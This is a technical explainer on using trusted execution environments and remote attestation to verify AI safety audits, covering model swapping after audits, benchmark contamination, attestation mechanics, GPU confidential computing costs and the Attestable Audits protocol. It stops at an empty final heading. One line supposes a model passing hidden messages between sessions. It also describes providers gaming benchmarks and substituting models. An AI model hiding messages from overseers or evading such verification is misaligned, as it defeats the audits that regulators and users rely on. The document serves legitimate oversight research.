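# Hardware-Independent Attestation and Trusted Execution Environments for Verifying AI Safety Properties

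## Why would anyone need proof of which code tested an AI model?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose memory the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. In a procedure called remote attestation, the processor signs a statement of which code it has loaded there, and someone elsewhere can check the signature. The procedure comes from ordinary computer security, where customers who rent machines in a data centre want some assurance that the operator isn't reading their data or changing their software.

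AI governance researchers adopted hardware-based attestation to check what AI developers claim about their models, such as that a particular safety test ran on a particular model and gave a particular score. The developer can keep the model secret and the tester can keep the questions secret, but everyone who accepts the result has to trust the company that made the chip. Hardware-independent attestation is evidence about a computation that does not depend on trusting a single chipmaker.

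### An audit among parties who do not trust each other

Suppose a company (the model provider) wants to sell a chat model to hospitals. An auditor has written 500 questions to test whether the model gives dangerous dosing advice. The provider won't hand over the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, because anyone who has them has the product. The auditor won't hand over the questions, because the provider could train on them. They could rent a machine from a cloud company, but neither trusts the cloud company. The regulator and the hospitals see only one published line, "harmful answers on 2% of prompts". *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) starts from much the same situation, which leaves room for at least four kinds of failure.

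A provider may submit one model for testing and sell another. Something close to this happened around April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 models. LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by human preference, said Meta had entered a version customised to please human raters, in a statement reproduced in Birchtree's *meta got tricky with llm benchmarks*. The unmodified release version ranked 32nd, according to the blog post *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks*. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. Based on these second-hand accounts, the problem was which model earned each score.

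Test questions can leak into training data, accidentally or deliberately, because benchmark makers usually post their test sets openly and developers collect training data from the open web. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which researchers wrote new problems comparable in difficulty to those in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and some models scored much lower on the new ones. Private questions avoid this problem only while they stay private, and an auditor who sends them through the provider's ordinary interface reveals them to the provider.

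Someone may alter the score, or run the test several times and report only the best result. A reader can't tell from the figure "2%" what computation produced it, if any. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits into four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the lowest, where auditors largely take the company's statements at face value.

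Finally, the provider may deploy a different model after the audit. This can happen without dishonesty, because developers keep adjusting models, filters and settings. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Providers also have a financial motive to switch, since a smaller or compressed model costs less to run.

Outsiders may be unable to tell from a model's answers whether it has been replaced with a compressed ("quantised") copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four openly available models. Classifiers trained on 10,000 text samples per version to tell original from copy were between 48.7% and 51.7% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Benchmark scores hardly changed either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice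 exam, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. A statistical comparison of whole sets of answers did better on larger models, but it performed no better than chance when the compressed copy supplied only a fifth of the answers. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

Log probabilities, the scores that a model assigns to each word it might produce next, give a stronger signal. But the provider has to expose them, and the tester needs a reference copy of the model, which rules out most proprietary models. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many checking methods still assume access to a model's internals or a cooperative provider.

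An undetectable model swap may do little harm in everyday use, but it can matter in a safety audit, which looks for rare failures. Cai and colleagues point out that quantisation or further training can unintentionally change a model's safety behaviour. An average score would be a poor way to detect such changes.

### The tools, one at a time

A cryptographic hash is a short string of fixed length that a program computes from a file of any size. Changing a single weight in the model produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same string. The provider can therefore publish the hash of its weights in March without revealing the weights, and anyone who holds a file in June can check whether it is the same one. The hospital only sends prompts and gets answers. It never holds the file, so somebody it trusts must compute the hash on the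 machine that runs the model.

An auditor can digitally sign the line "harmful answers on 2% of prompts" by combining it with a secret key to compute a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the auditor issued the line, and the check fails if someone changes the 2 to a 1. The signature doesn't show whether the 2% figure is correct.

The hospital knows that the public key belongs to the auditor because someone it already trusts has signed a statement saying so, called a certificate. Someone else may vouch for that signer in turn, which creates a certificate chain. A web browser follows such a chain each time it opens a bank's page, from the bank's key up to a root key that came with the browser. In a TEE, the chain runs from the chip's signing key up to a root key of the hardware vendor, the company that makes the TEE hardware and certifies the keys. Gloria Z (2026)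 explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that without the chain, a reader learns only that some key signed the hash.

Schnabl and colleagues describe the TEE as "a small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer". *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an iPhone, which keeps the face data for unlocking its screen in a physically distinct part of the device. In the hospital audit, the cloud company could still switch the machine off, but an employee who copied the TEE's memory should get only scrambled data, although researchers have broken such protections before.

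In remote attestation, the hardware records a hash of the code and settings, called a measurement, as the TEE starts. It then signs a statement containing that measurement, called the attestation report. In the example, the auditor compares the measurement with the hash of the test program that both sides agreed on, and sends in its questions only if the two match. The word "attestation" has a looser use in AI governance. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* also applies it to assurances about a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Remote attestation is much narrower, and a valid report doesn't show that the test program is useful.

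The relying party is anyone who makes a decision based on an attestation report. For example, the auditor relies on a report when it releases its questions, and a hospital does when it signs the purchase order. They may rely on the same report for different reasons and accept different risks.

A transparency log is a public, append-only record in which anyone can detect later changes. If the provider posts a signed result of 2% in March, it cannot quietly replace it with 1% in June, because people who saved the earlier state of the log would see the mismatch. Making the provider post its bad runs requires a separate rule, such as a regulator refusing to consider results from unannounced runs.

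### Integrity and confidentiality

The audit needs to guarantee both integrity and confidentiality. Integrity means that the stated code ran on the stated inputs and that nobody altered the result. Confidentiality means that the weights and the questions stayed secret. The hospital cares mostly about integrity when it reads the score, but the provider and the auditor would not take part without confidentiality.

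Either guarantee can fail while the other holds. If the provider published its weights and the auditor published its questions, anyone could rerun the test to check the result, which would have integrity but no secrecy. Conversely, a machine might keep every weight encrypted while running a test program that the provider has cut down to the 100 easiest questions, so the weights would stay secret but the result would lack integrity.

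In practice, confidentiality depends on integrity. A TEE protects data only inside its own boundary, so a program that forwards everything it receives to another server exposes the data without breaking any encryption. In an example from Gloria Z, a user rents a TEE from Amazon's cloud, runs a personal assistant in it, and confirms by attestation that the right software is running. The assistant still sends its prompts to Anthropic, not because of a malfunction but because its language model runs outside the TEE. The user needs to know what the program does as well as that it is the right program, and so does an auditor about to send in 500 secret questions.

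Some measures that make an audit's result more trustworthy make its data less confidential. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makes of TEE, so that each relying party can choose which attestation to believe, but they note that this weakens confidentiality because one broken TEE is enough to leak the data. Suppose, for illustration, that an audit uses three makes of TEE, each with an independent 10% chance that an attacker has broken it. If the relying party insists that all three agree, an attacker must have broken all three to fake a score, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The probability that at least one is broken, which is enough for a leak, is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 27%. A leak is also harder to remedy, because the parties can rerun a doubtful test but cannot recall leaked weights.

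### What "hardware-independent" can mean

Hardware independence, in its weak sense, means using a common format for attestation reports, which vendors otherwise lay out differently. One checking program can then read them all. This saves the hospital some engineering work, but every report still depends on the vendor whose root key is used to verify it.

The middle sense is agreement among several vendors. If the same audit gives the same score on a machine with AMD's TEE and on another with Intel's, a flaw or a corrupt employee at one vendor can no longer produce a false result alone. The relying party still trusts hardware, but spreads that trust across vendors.

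In the strong sense, hardware-independent attestation uses no trusted hardware. The evidence might be a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its secret inputs. Or someone allowed to see the inputs could repeat the computation on their own machines. Zero-knowledge proofs fit the hospital's problem well in principle, but Reuel and colleagues report that the computation they require is still an obstacle for larger models.

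TEE attestation by itself is none of these, because it relies on one vendor's chip, firmware and keys. Schnabl and colleagues state that users of their prototype must trust Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Cai and colleagues describe TEEs as moving trust from the provider to the hardware manufacturer. That can be an improvement, since a chip maker usually has less to gain from a flattering safety score than the company selling the model. It seems less of one when the vendor has other roles, as in the AWS prototype, where the vendor also owned the data centre.

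### From verifiable claims to verifiable audits

Applying this machinery to AI claims is a fairly recent idea. When Brundage, Avin and colleagues wrote their 2020 report, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had little means of checking whether anyone followed them. The report's authors called for "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that people can assess as more or less likely to be true using evidence and argument. One of their ten recommendations was that industry and academia develop security features for AI chips, because TEEs then existed only on general-purpose hardware. They also anticipated the substitution problem, suggesting that checks on cloud hardware could provide assurance that an AI service is not running a less powerful model than advertised.

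The 2020 report treated third-party auditing and secure hardware as separate mechanisms. Reuel and colleagues combined them in 2024, when they listed "verifiable audits" among the open problems of technical AI governance, meaning technical work that supports the governing of AI. In their sketch, the developer first loads the whole pipeline (the model and the steps that process its inputs and outputs) into a group of TEEs. The auditor examines it there and obtains a certificate of exactly what it examined, which goes into a public registry. Later, a user asks for a certificate with each answer and compares it with the one in the registry. If the developer has changed anything in the pipeline since the audit, the certificates will not match.

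Reuel and colleagues acknowledged gaps in the scheme. Developers may change their pipelines more often than auditors can audit them. All evaluation and use would have to take place inside TEEs, with a computing overhead that they thought would limit the method to a few critical systems. Users would need something as effortless as a browser's warning about an insecure website. It was also unclear how well the scheme would stop an auditor from stealing the weights. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype of a similar scheme the following year.

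Not every audit needs proof this strong. In their January 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors at the second of their four levels use statistical signatures to check whether the audited model is the deployed one. This may be enough if the company is careless but not actively deceptive. Hardware attestation appears only at the fourth level, which is meant for cases where a well-resourced company or state is trying to cheat. They call that level infeasible today, but it involves much more than proving that 500 questions went to one particular model. Auditors would monitor a company's entire computing infrastructure and destroy samples of its chips to look for tampering.

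## How does a processor prove what code it is running?

In the hospital example, the cloud company controls the rented machine's operating system, network connection and building, so the proof has to start with the processor when the machine powers on.

### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. Firmware, the low-level software stored on the machine, loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel reads its settings and starts the application, which here is the agreed test program. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next stage before starting it and adds that hash to a measurement register, a small piece of protected storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide for running AI models in TEEs, includes the boot process, the operating system and the application among the things to measure.

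Measured boot doesn't stop anything from running. A machine with an altered kernel starts normally, but it ends up with a different value in its register. (Secure boot, a separate feature, blocks software that lacks an approved signature.)

Software can't write a value of its choice into the register. It can only update the register by this rule:

new = H(old || H(component))

H is a hash function, "old" is the register's current value, and || joins two strings end to end. The register starts at zero. Each value depends on the one before it, so one short register can record a long list of components and the order in which they loaded.

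Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so suppose that every hash has two digits, and that updating the register means multiplying the old value by 7, adding the component's hash and keeping the last two digits. Suppose also that the cloud company has changed one line in the settings file so that the machine logs every prompt.

| Component loaded | Its hash | Register, agreed settings | Register, logging switched on |
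|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 00 | 00 |
| Firmware | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Kernel | 45 | 29 | 29 |
| Settings file | 83, or 17 with logging on | 86 | 20 |
| Test program | 31 | 33 | 71 |

The test program has the same hash in both cases, but the final value is 71 instead of the 33 the auditor expected, so the auditor withholds its questions. The final value doesn't show which component changed. To find out, the auditor would need the list of individual hashes, which it could check by applying the same rule and confirming that the result is 71.

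Malicious software might try to restore the register to its expected value by adding an invented hash. This is easy in the two-digit version, where adding 36 to a register at 71 brings it back to 33 (7 × 71 + 36 = 533, which ends in 33). A real hash function makes this impractical.

The first stage is a weak point in principle because nothing earlier can measure it. Everyone has to trust the hardware or firmware that takes the first measurement. This component is called the root of trust.

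### The signed report

The correct measurement is 33, but anyone can type "33" into a message. The program inside the TEE therefore requests an attestation report from the hardware, which signs the measurement with a key that the machine's operator should be unable to read. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) describes the exchange for Intel's SGX, an early TEE. The checking party first sends a nonce, a fresh random number. The program inside the TEE then prepares a response and a public key, and the hardware uses one signature to tie both to the measurement.

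Without the nonce, the cloud company could load the correct program on Monday and save the signed report. On Tuesday it could load a modified program and send the auditor Monday's report, whose signature is still valid. The auditor can prevent this by choosing a new random number on Tuesday and rejecting any report that doesn't contain it.

The public key solves a different problem. The auditor must encrypt its questions so that only the program it has just checked can read them, and every message passes through the cloud company's network. If the TEE sent its public key in a separate message, the company could swap in a key of its own, read the questions and pass them on. Inside the report, a swapped key would break the signature. (Whether the auditor is then connected to the machine it thinks it is remains a harder question, because an attacker may relay messages from somewhere else.)

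The auditor follows the certificate chain from the signing key up to the hardware vendor's root key and checks that the vendor has not revoked any certificate in it. The auditor also checks the firmware versions in the report, since a genuine chip may be running firmware with a known flaw. Then the auditor compares the measurement with a reference value, the value an uncompromised machine running the agreed software would produce.

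Somebody has to compute that reference value from software that everyone has examined. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise giving all parties access to the source code, but the machine runs a binary compiled from it. If the provider alone compiles the source, the auditor can't rule out an extra function that copies the questions. Their first remedy is a reproducible build, which lets anyone compile the same source into an identical binary. The provider publishes its binary, the auditor compiles the source again, and the two compare the results. Turning source code into a TEE image usually involves compiling it and packaging it twice, and each step has to give identical output every time. Where that isn't possible, the parties can use analysis tools to compare the binary with the source, or rely on a build that a third party has already examined.

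The weights don't need to be part of the image. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend, the program in the TEE is a general loader that contains no secrets. It fetches and decrypts the weights after it starts, so one reference value can serve for many models.

### Releasing the secrets

The provider encrypts its weights in advance and can store the encrypted file almost anywhere. It keeps the key in a key management service (KMS), a server that controls who may use the keys it holds. When the test program starts, it generates a temporary key pair and sends the KMS an attestation report containing the public key. The KMS checks the report, encrypts the weights' key with that public key and sends back the result. Only the program in the TEE holds the private key, so the cloud company can relay the message but can't decrypt it. The auditor can release its questions in the same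 way.

With this arrangement, a thief needs more than a password, at least in theory, because the KMS releases the key only to a program with the right measurement. But this protection depends on who can change the KMS's rules. The cloud company's own KMS is the most convenient choice, and some of these services can check attestation reports without extra software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker who takes over the provider's administrator account on Amazon's cloud could edit the rule and decrypt the weights without a TEE.

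The provider could instead run a KMS on its own machine. The attacker could then no longer edit the rule through the cloud account, but the provider would have to protect the keys, secure the network connection and write the code that checks reports, which is easy to get wrong. The provider could also run the KMS inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's guidance on protecting model weights effectively requires this at its two highest security levels. However, some TEEs keep no data when they shut down, so a KMS inside one must stay on to keep its keys.

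### Four kinds of TEE

The steps are similar across manufacturers, but the protected area differs in size, and so does the measurement.

| TEE | What it isolates | What it measures | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one application (an "enclave") | The code and data loaded into the enclave | A special Intel enclave on the same machine, with a key that Intel certifies |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | The virtual machine's initial memory and its layout | A security processor inside the AMD chip, with a key that AMD certifies |
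| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | The virtual machine's initial contents, plus registers that its software updates during boot | An Intel enclave outside the virtual machine, with a key that Intel certifies |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A separate virtual machine split off from the customer's rented one | The enclave image, including its kernel and application | Amazon's Nitro system, with a key that Amazon certifies |

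SGX, which Intel introduced in 2015, has the smallest protected area and so the least software to trust, but it is awkward to use. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran language models in both of Intel's TEEs, SGX and TDX, and found TDX considerably easier to use because ordinary software runs in it unchanged. But with TDX, the relying party has to trust an entire operating system and its services.

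SEV-SNP and TDX protect a whole virtual machine in this way, including its operating system, and the result is called a confidential virtual machine. The cloud company's staff may still have a way in. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Kubernetes, a common system for managing cloud software. An administrator with full rights can use an ordinary Kubernetes command to open a session inside the confidential virtual machine, which bypasses the memory encryption. The paper's system therefore hashes the application separately, gives the decryption keys only to that application, and switches off the features that would let an administrator copy its memory.

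The TEEs also differ in when they can produce a report. AMD's first two versions of SEV could produce one only while the virtual machine was starting. With SEV-SNP, the virtual machine can request a new report at any time, as Ménétrey and colleagues explain. An auditor can therefore send a new nonce halfway through a long test. But the new report still contains the measurement taken at launch, so it wouldn't by itself reveal that a program had changed since then.

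Nitro Enclaves is the only one of the four for which the hardware vendor is always the cloud company too. With the other three, the auditor can at least choose a cloud company that did not make the chip.

### Adding a GPU

Large language models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the protected processor. In an ordinary server, the weights and the questions would cross a connection to the GPU, where the cloud company could read them. One workaround is to give the TEE exclusive access to an ordinary GPU, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "not airtight" because the data still crosses the connection unencrypted.

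NVIDIA has built TEE features into its data-centre GPUs since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examines the H100 version. To work as a TEE, the GPU needs a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD main processor. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture, and only a security processor within the GPU can use it. When the GPU starts, it creates a second key for signing attestation reports and certifies it with the identity key.

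The GPU's report resembles the processor's. Software in the confidential virtual machine sends a nonce, and the GPU returns a signed report containing the nonce and its measurements. The software relies on NVIDIA for each step of checking this report. It follows the certificate chain to NVIDIA and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. It then downloads NVIDIA's lists of correct values for that driver and firmware version and compares each one with the report.

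The virtual machine's driver and the GPU also agree on a shared secret and use it to derive keys that encrypt the traffic between them. Because the GPU isn't allowed to read the virtual machine's private memory, the processor encrypts the data and copies it to a shared staging area, where the GPU fetches it and then decrypts it. The data is unencrypted inside the GPU, but barriers block access from outside. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's security claims don't cover an attacker who opens the chip package and probes its memory, an attack that would be difficult and would probably destroy the chip.

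An auditor needs both reports. The GPU's report covers its identity, firmware and security mode, but not the test program, which appears only in the processor's measurement. The processor's report doesn't show that the GPU is genuine or has its protection switched on. NVIDIA therefore offers a service that checks the two together, and secrets such as the weights' decryption key go into the virtual machine only after both pass. Schambach and colleagues timed this joint check for Intel TDX with one H200, and it averaged 1.16 seconds over 100 attempts. They ran the checking service on the same machine to exclude network delays. They also skipped one signature check because their hardware was pre-production, and left out some GPU measurements that the checking software did not yet support. A complete check may take longer, but it normally happens once, at the start.

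Outsiders can confirm only part of this, because NVIDIA has published some of its software but keeps most of the relevant firmware closed. Gu and colleagues had to work out the design by intercepting messages between components and reading patents. They couldn't establish which of two internal processors produces the attestation report, because an NVIDIA talk and the company's patents named different ones. They considered the uncertainty harmless, as both processors are inside the trusted area.

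### How many GPUs can take part

A large model has to be split across several GPUs, which constantly exchange partial results over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. On Hopper, a customer who wants several protected GPUs has to take the whole connected group, and the traffic between them is unencrypted. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts this traffic. NVIDIA states that its B200 and B300 servers support up to eight GPUs in confidential mode.

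Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested how a B300 server divides its GPUs among customers in fixed groups of one, two, four or eight. They confirmed that two customers could each use a protected pair of GPUs at the same time, and measured 510 GB per second between the GPUs in a pair. A software fault kept them from testing all eight GPUs, but Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models across eight B200s in confidential mode.

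Yin and Wang also found that the customer can't check the software that sets up the groups and programs the switches that route traffic between GPUs. This software runs on the cloud company's side, and neither it nor its routing tables appear in any attestation report. Blackwell's encryption should keep misrouted data unreadable, but the customer has to trust the cloud company to route the data correctly.

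Eight GPUs have enough memory for most openly available models. Yin and Wang observed 267 GiB of usable memory on each B300, or about 2.3 trillion bytes across eight. At one byte per weight, that holds about 2.3 trillion weights, minus the working memory the model needs while it runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the largest models had up to a few trillion weights. A model of that size would need stronger compression or more than one server, and neither Yin and Wang nor Asad and Grunseid measured confidential mode across servers.

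### What it costs to run

In July 2026 NVIDIA claimed that inference (running a trained model) reaches up to 98% of its normal performance in confidential mode. A month earlier, Tanya Verma and Jules Drean of Tinfoil, a company that sells access to models running in TEEs, had reported far more varied results in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (2026). They found that confidential mode increased the delay between tokens (the word fragments a model produces one after another) by anywhere from about 1% to over 100%.

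Both companies profit from the technology, as do Confidential.ai, which employs Asad and Grunseid, and Phala, which employs Yin and Wang. Some of Schambach's co-authors work for Scontain, which sells the software used in their system. Chrapek and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, are more independent. So are Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), who wrote *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* and work for Anonym, a Mozilla company that doesn't make TEE hardware. The table gives throughput in tokens produced per second.

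| Measured by | Hardware and model | Conditions | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 server, Qwen3.5 397B | SGLang software with fixes, 4 to 256 requests at once | Throughput down 1.0% to 7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | SGLang with fixes, long answers | Throughput down about 1.5% on four, 3% on eight |
| Yin and Wang | B300, several models | Mostly vLLM software with default settings | Throughput down 1.1% to 27.6% |
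| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s, Kimi K2.6 | vLLM, 1 to 32 requests at once | Delay between tokens up 118% (one request) to 49% (32 requests) |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, Llama 3.1 8B | Short prompts, batches of 1 to 64 | Throughput down 62.8% (batch of 1) to 35.0% (batch of 64) |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 on Google Cloud, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 30B | Steady 10 and 5 requests per second | Throughput down 15.0% and 17.5%, wait for first token up 21.8% and 27.8% |
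| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Various batch and prompt sizes | Throughput down 4% to 8% |

The table's throughput figures for Wang and colleagues differ from the 17.7% and 21.1% in their abstract because they divided the loss by the confidential result, while the table divides it by the normal result, as in the other rows. Their test machine also had secure boot switched off, so its configuration was not quite one a careful auditor would accept.

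Most of the spread comes from the encrypted link between processor and GPU, because each crossing adds a fixed delay however little data it carries. Calculation inside the GPU is barely slower, and Yin and Wang timed a large matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8% of its normal speed. Asad and Grunseid found that sending the GPU a single command took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode and 3.45 without it. They then imitated one step of text generation, which required about 181 commands. The step took 2.41 times as long as normal when they sent the commands one by one, but only 1.04 times as long when they recorded the whole sequence in advance and sent it as a single command.

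A small model that answers one short request at a time does worst, as in the 62.8% loss, because the GPU does little work per crossing. Large batches reduce the loss by giving the GPU more work per crossing. The software matters as much. Many programs speed up ordinary GPUs by moving data in the background while the next step starts, but in confidential mode those transfers block one another. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the loss for one model by changing a single setting to turn off background transfers. Verma and Drean got their 1% figure with NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, which NVIDIA had already adapted to confidential mode.

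NVIDIA's claim is believable for the conditions it tested, with a large model and recently corrected software. But "up to 98%" describes the favourable end of the results, and the same table includes a result of 92.5%. The figure also leaves out the wait for the first token, which NVIDIA says it measured. That wait rose by more than a fifth in both of Wang and colleagues' tests. The two independent groups used the older H100, so every Blackwell figure here comes from a company with a commercial interest in the results.

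Training loses more performance because the GPUs exchange more data. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10% to 13% on eight B200s. Verma and Drean measured a loss of 18% to 32% when fine-tuning models on eight H200s or B300s.

An auditor could do without the GPU for smaller models. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 on Intel processors alone, in SGX and TDX, and lost under 10% of throughput in most tests. The largest version, with 70 billion weights, didn't fit in the memory attached to one processor, and on two it was slower than their target of a word every 200 milliseconds.

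A safety benchmark can limit these slowdowns because the auditor has all 500 questions at the start and no user waiting for a reply, so it can send them in large batches. A test that normally takes ten hours would take about 10.8 at NVIDIA's worst figure, and 27 at the worst in the table. Tests that look inside the model while it runs may be slower because their tools often have to send commands one at a time. Verma and Drean found that sending commands this way added 25 to 35 percentage points to the delay. If the provider has to attest every answer it gives to hospitals after the audit, the slowdown lasts as long as the service runs. At the 15% loss that Wang and colleagues measured for Mistral 7B, the provider would need about 18% more GPUs to serve the same number of users.

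## How can a safety benchmark produce a result that others can check?

In June 2025, Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge published Attestable Audits, a design that covers every step from uploading the model to providing a score that a hospital can look up. They assume the same distrust as in the hospital example, except that the auditor shows its test code and questions to a regulator.

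The design has three protocols, and each runs in its own TEE. The *prepare* protocol makes a smaller copy of the model when the full one doesn't fit in the TEE that will test it. The *audit* protocol runs the benchmark. The *inference* protocol answers users' prompts and links each answer to the audit score.

### Six goals and two adversaries

Schnabl and colleagues set six security goals.

| Goal | What it requires |
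|---|---|
| G1. Model verifiability | The attestation contains hashes of the model's weights and code |
| G2. Audit verifiability | Each result belongs to one approved version of the audit |
| G3. Confidentiality | The weights and the audit data stay secret |
| G4. Transparency | Hashes of the TEE's software image, the model and the audit are public, and others can verify how the image was built |
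| G5. Statelessness | Nothing from one user's session remains in memory for the next |
| G6. Output verifiability | A user can confirm that an answer came from the audited model |

Goals G1 to G3 cover the audit, while G5 and G6 matter once hospitals start using the model. To meet G5, each user session gets a fresh TEE with blank memory and no permanent storage. This keeps one hospital's prompts away from the next user and prevents a model from passing hidden messages between sessions.

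The network adversary (A1) can intercept, alter and forge any message between the parties. Schnabl and colleagues exclude attacks that only block traffic. That exclusion weakens an audit, because someone who controls the network could stop a bad score from reaching the public log, even though they couldn't improve the score.

The physical and privileged adversary (A2) controls the machine. It can copy the memory, return a virtual machine to an earlier state, or look for side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing. The design relies on the TEE's isolation and memory encryption to stop it. In the prototype, AWS is both the TEE vendor and the machine operator, so the design can't protect against AWS itself.

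### Prepare: making a smaller copy

The TEE starts from a public software image and publishes an attestation report containing a new public key. The provider checks the report, then generates a one-off key and encrypts the full model with it. It encrypts the one-off key with the TEE's public key, so that only the TEE can decrypt it, and sends the encrypted model and key to the TEE. If the network adversary changes the encrypted model, decryption fails.

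Inside the TEE, the program decrypts the model, quantises it to make a small copy and hashes both versions. Suppose, with two-digit hashes again, that the full model's hash is 51 and the small copy's is 27. The TEE publishes an attestation that binds 51 to 27, encrypts the small copy with the one-off key, sends it back to the provider and shuts down. Anyone can check in the log that a known program turned model 51 into model 27, without seeing either model.

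The paper's pseudocode has an error at this step. It encrypts the small copy with the *locked* version of the one-off key, which has already been sent over the network where others could record it. The paper's text describes the step correctly, but if an engineer followed the pseudocode, anyone who had recorded the traffic could decrypt the small model.

### Audit: producing the score

A second TEE starts and publishes a new public key in the same way. The provider uploads the small model, and the auditor uploads its test code and questions, which it has already agreed with the regulator. Each encrypts its files with its own one-off key, so neither can read what the other sends.

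The provider takes a risk by letting a program it has never seen run next to its weights. The TEE therefore runs the model and the test code in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which they can't interfere with the rest of the TEE or change earlier measurements. The test code also returns only one aggregated result. A percentage with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, or about 10 bits of information, whereas a model with 8 billion weights at 4 bits each contains 32 billion bits. A malicious auditor could hardly extract the weights that way as long as the TEE rejects any result that isn't a short number, but the pseudocode doesn't include such a check.

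Suppose the test code and questions together have the hash 64, and the model gives harmful answers to 2% of the prompts. The published attestation should bind together the model's hash (27), the audit's hash (64) and the 2% result. Schnabl and colleagues describe this in their text, but their pseudocode signs only the two hashes and publishes the result separately. The cloud company could then attach the genuine signature to a false score of 1%. Signing the result along with the hashes would prevent this.

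The hash 64 also commits the auditor to its questions. If the auditor retires the test after a few years and publishes it, anyone can hash the files and confirm that they are the ones used for the old score.

### Inference: linking an answer to the score

A third TEE downloads the two attestations from the log and includes them and a new public key in its opening report. The provider then uploads the full model. The TEE hashes it and shuts down unless the hash is 51.

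A hospital checks the opening report and sends an encrypted prompt. The TEE runs the model in a sandbox and returns the answer with another attestation that binds the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. The hospital's software can follow the links from the answer to model 51, from 51 to its small copy 27, and from 27 to audit 64 and the score of 2%. The provider can also serve the small copy directly, in which case the link from 51 to 27 isn't needed.

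The last attestation can serve as evidence. If the model recommends a lethal dose, the hospital can show the regulator a signed record that the audited model gave this answer to this prompt. The TEE encrypts the record and sends it only to the hospital, so the hospital decides whether to disclose it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest a similar use after a self-driving car accident, when the operator may have to prove in court which model drove the car and that an auditor had tested it.

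The paper omits some details of the three protocols, including protection against replayed messages and a way to change keys over time. It also acknowledges that users may still be able to extract information about a model by sending it many prompts, which no TEE prevents.

### The prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, using Meta's openly available Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model at 4 bits per weight. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU, XSum and ToxicChat. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam. For XSum, the model writes a short summary of a document, which is scored on how close its meaning is to that of a reference summary, with a maximum score of 1. ToxicChat contains user messages, some written to get around the model's safety training, and a separate classifier is used to count the toxic replies.

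They repeated the tests without an enclave, once with the same number of processor cores and once on a machine with the same price. They also ran the uncompressed model at 16 bits per weight on an NVIDIA L40S GPU.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
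| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum similarity | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The timings cover reading prompts and generating replies, but not other work such as copying the model into the enclave, which took up to two minutes. If every user session needs a fresh enclave, as G5 requires, each user might wait that long before the first prompt unless the provider loads some enclaves in advance.

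### What the enclave costs

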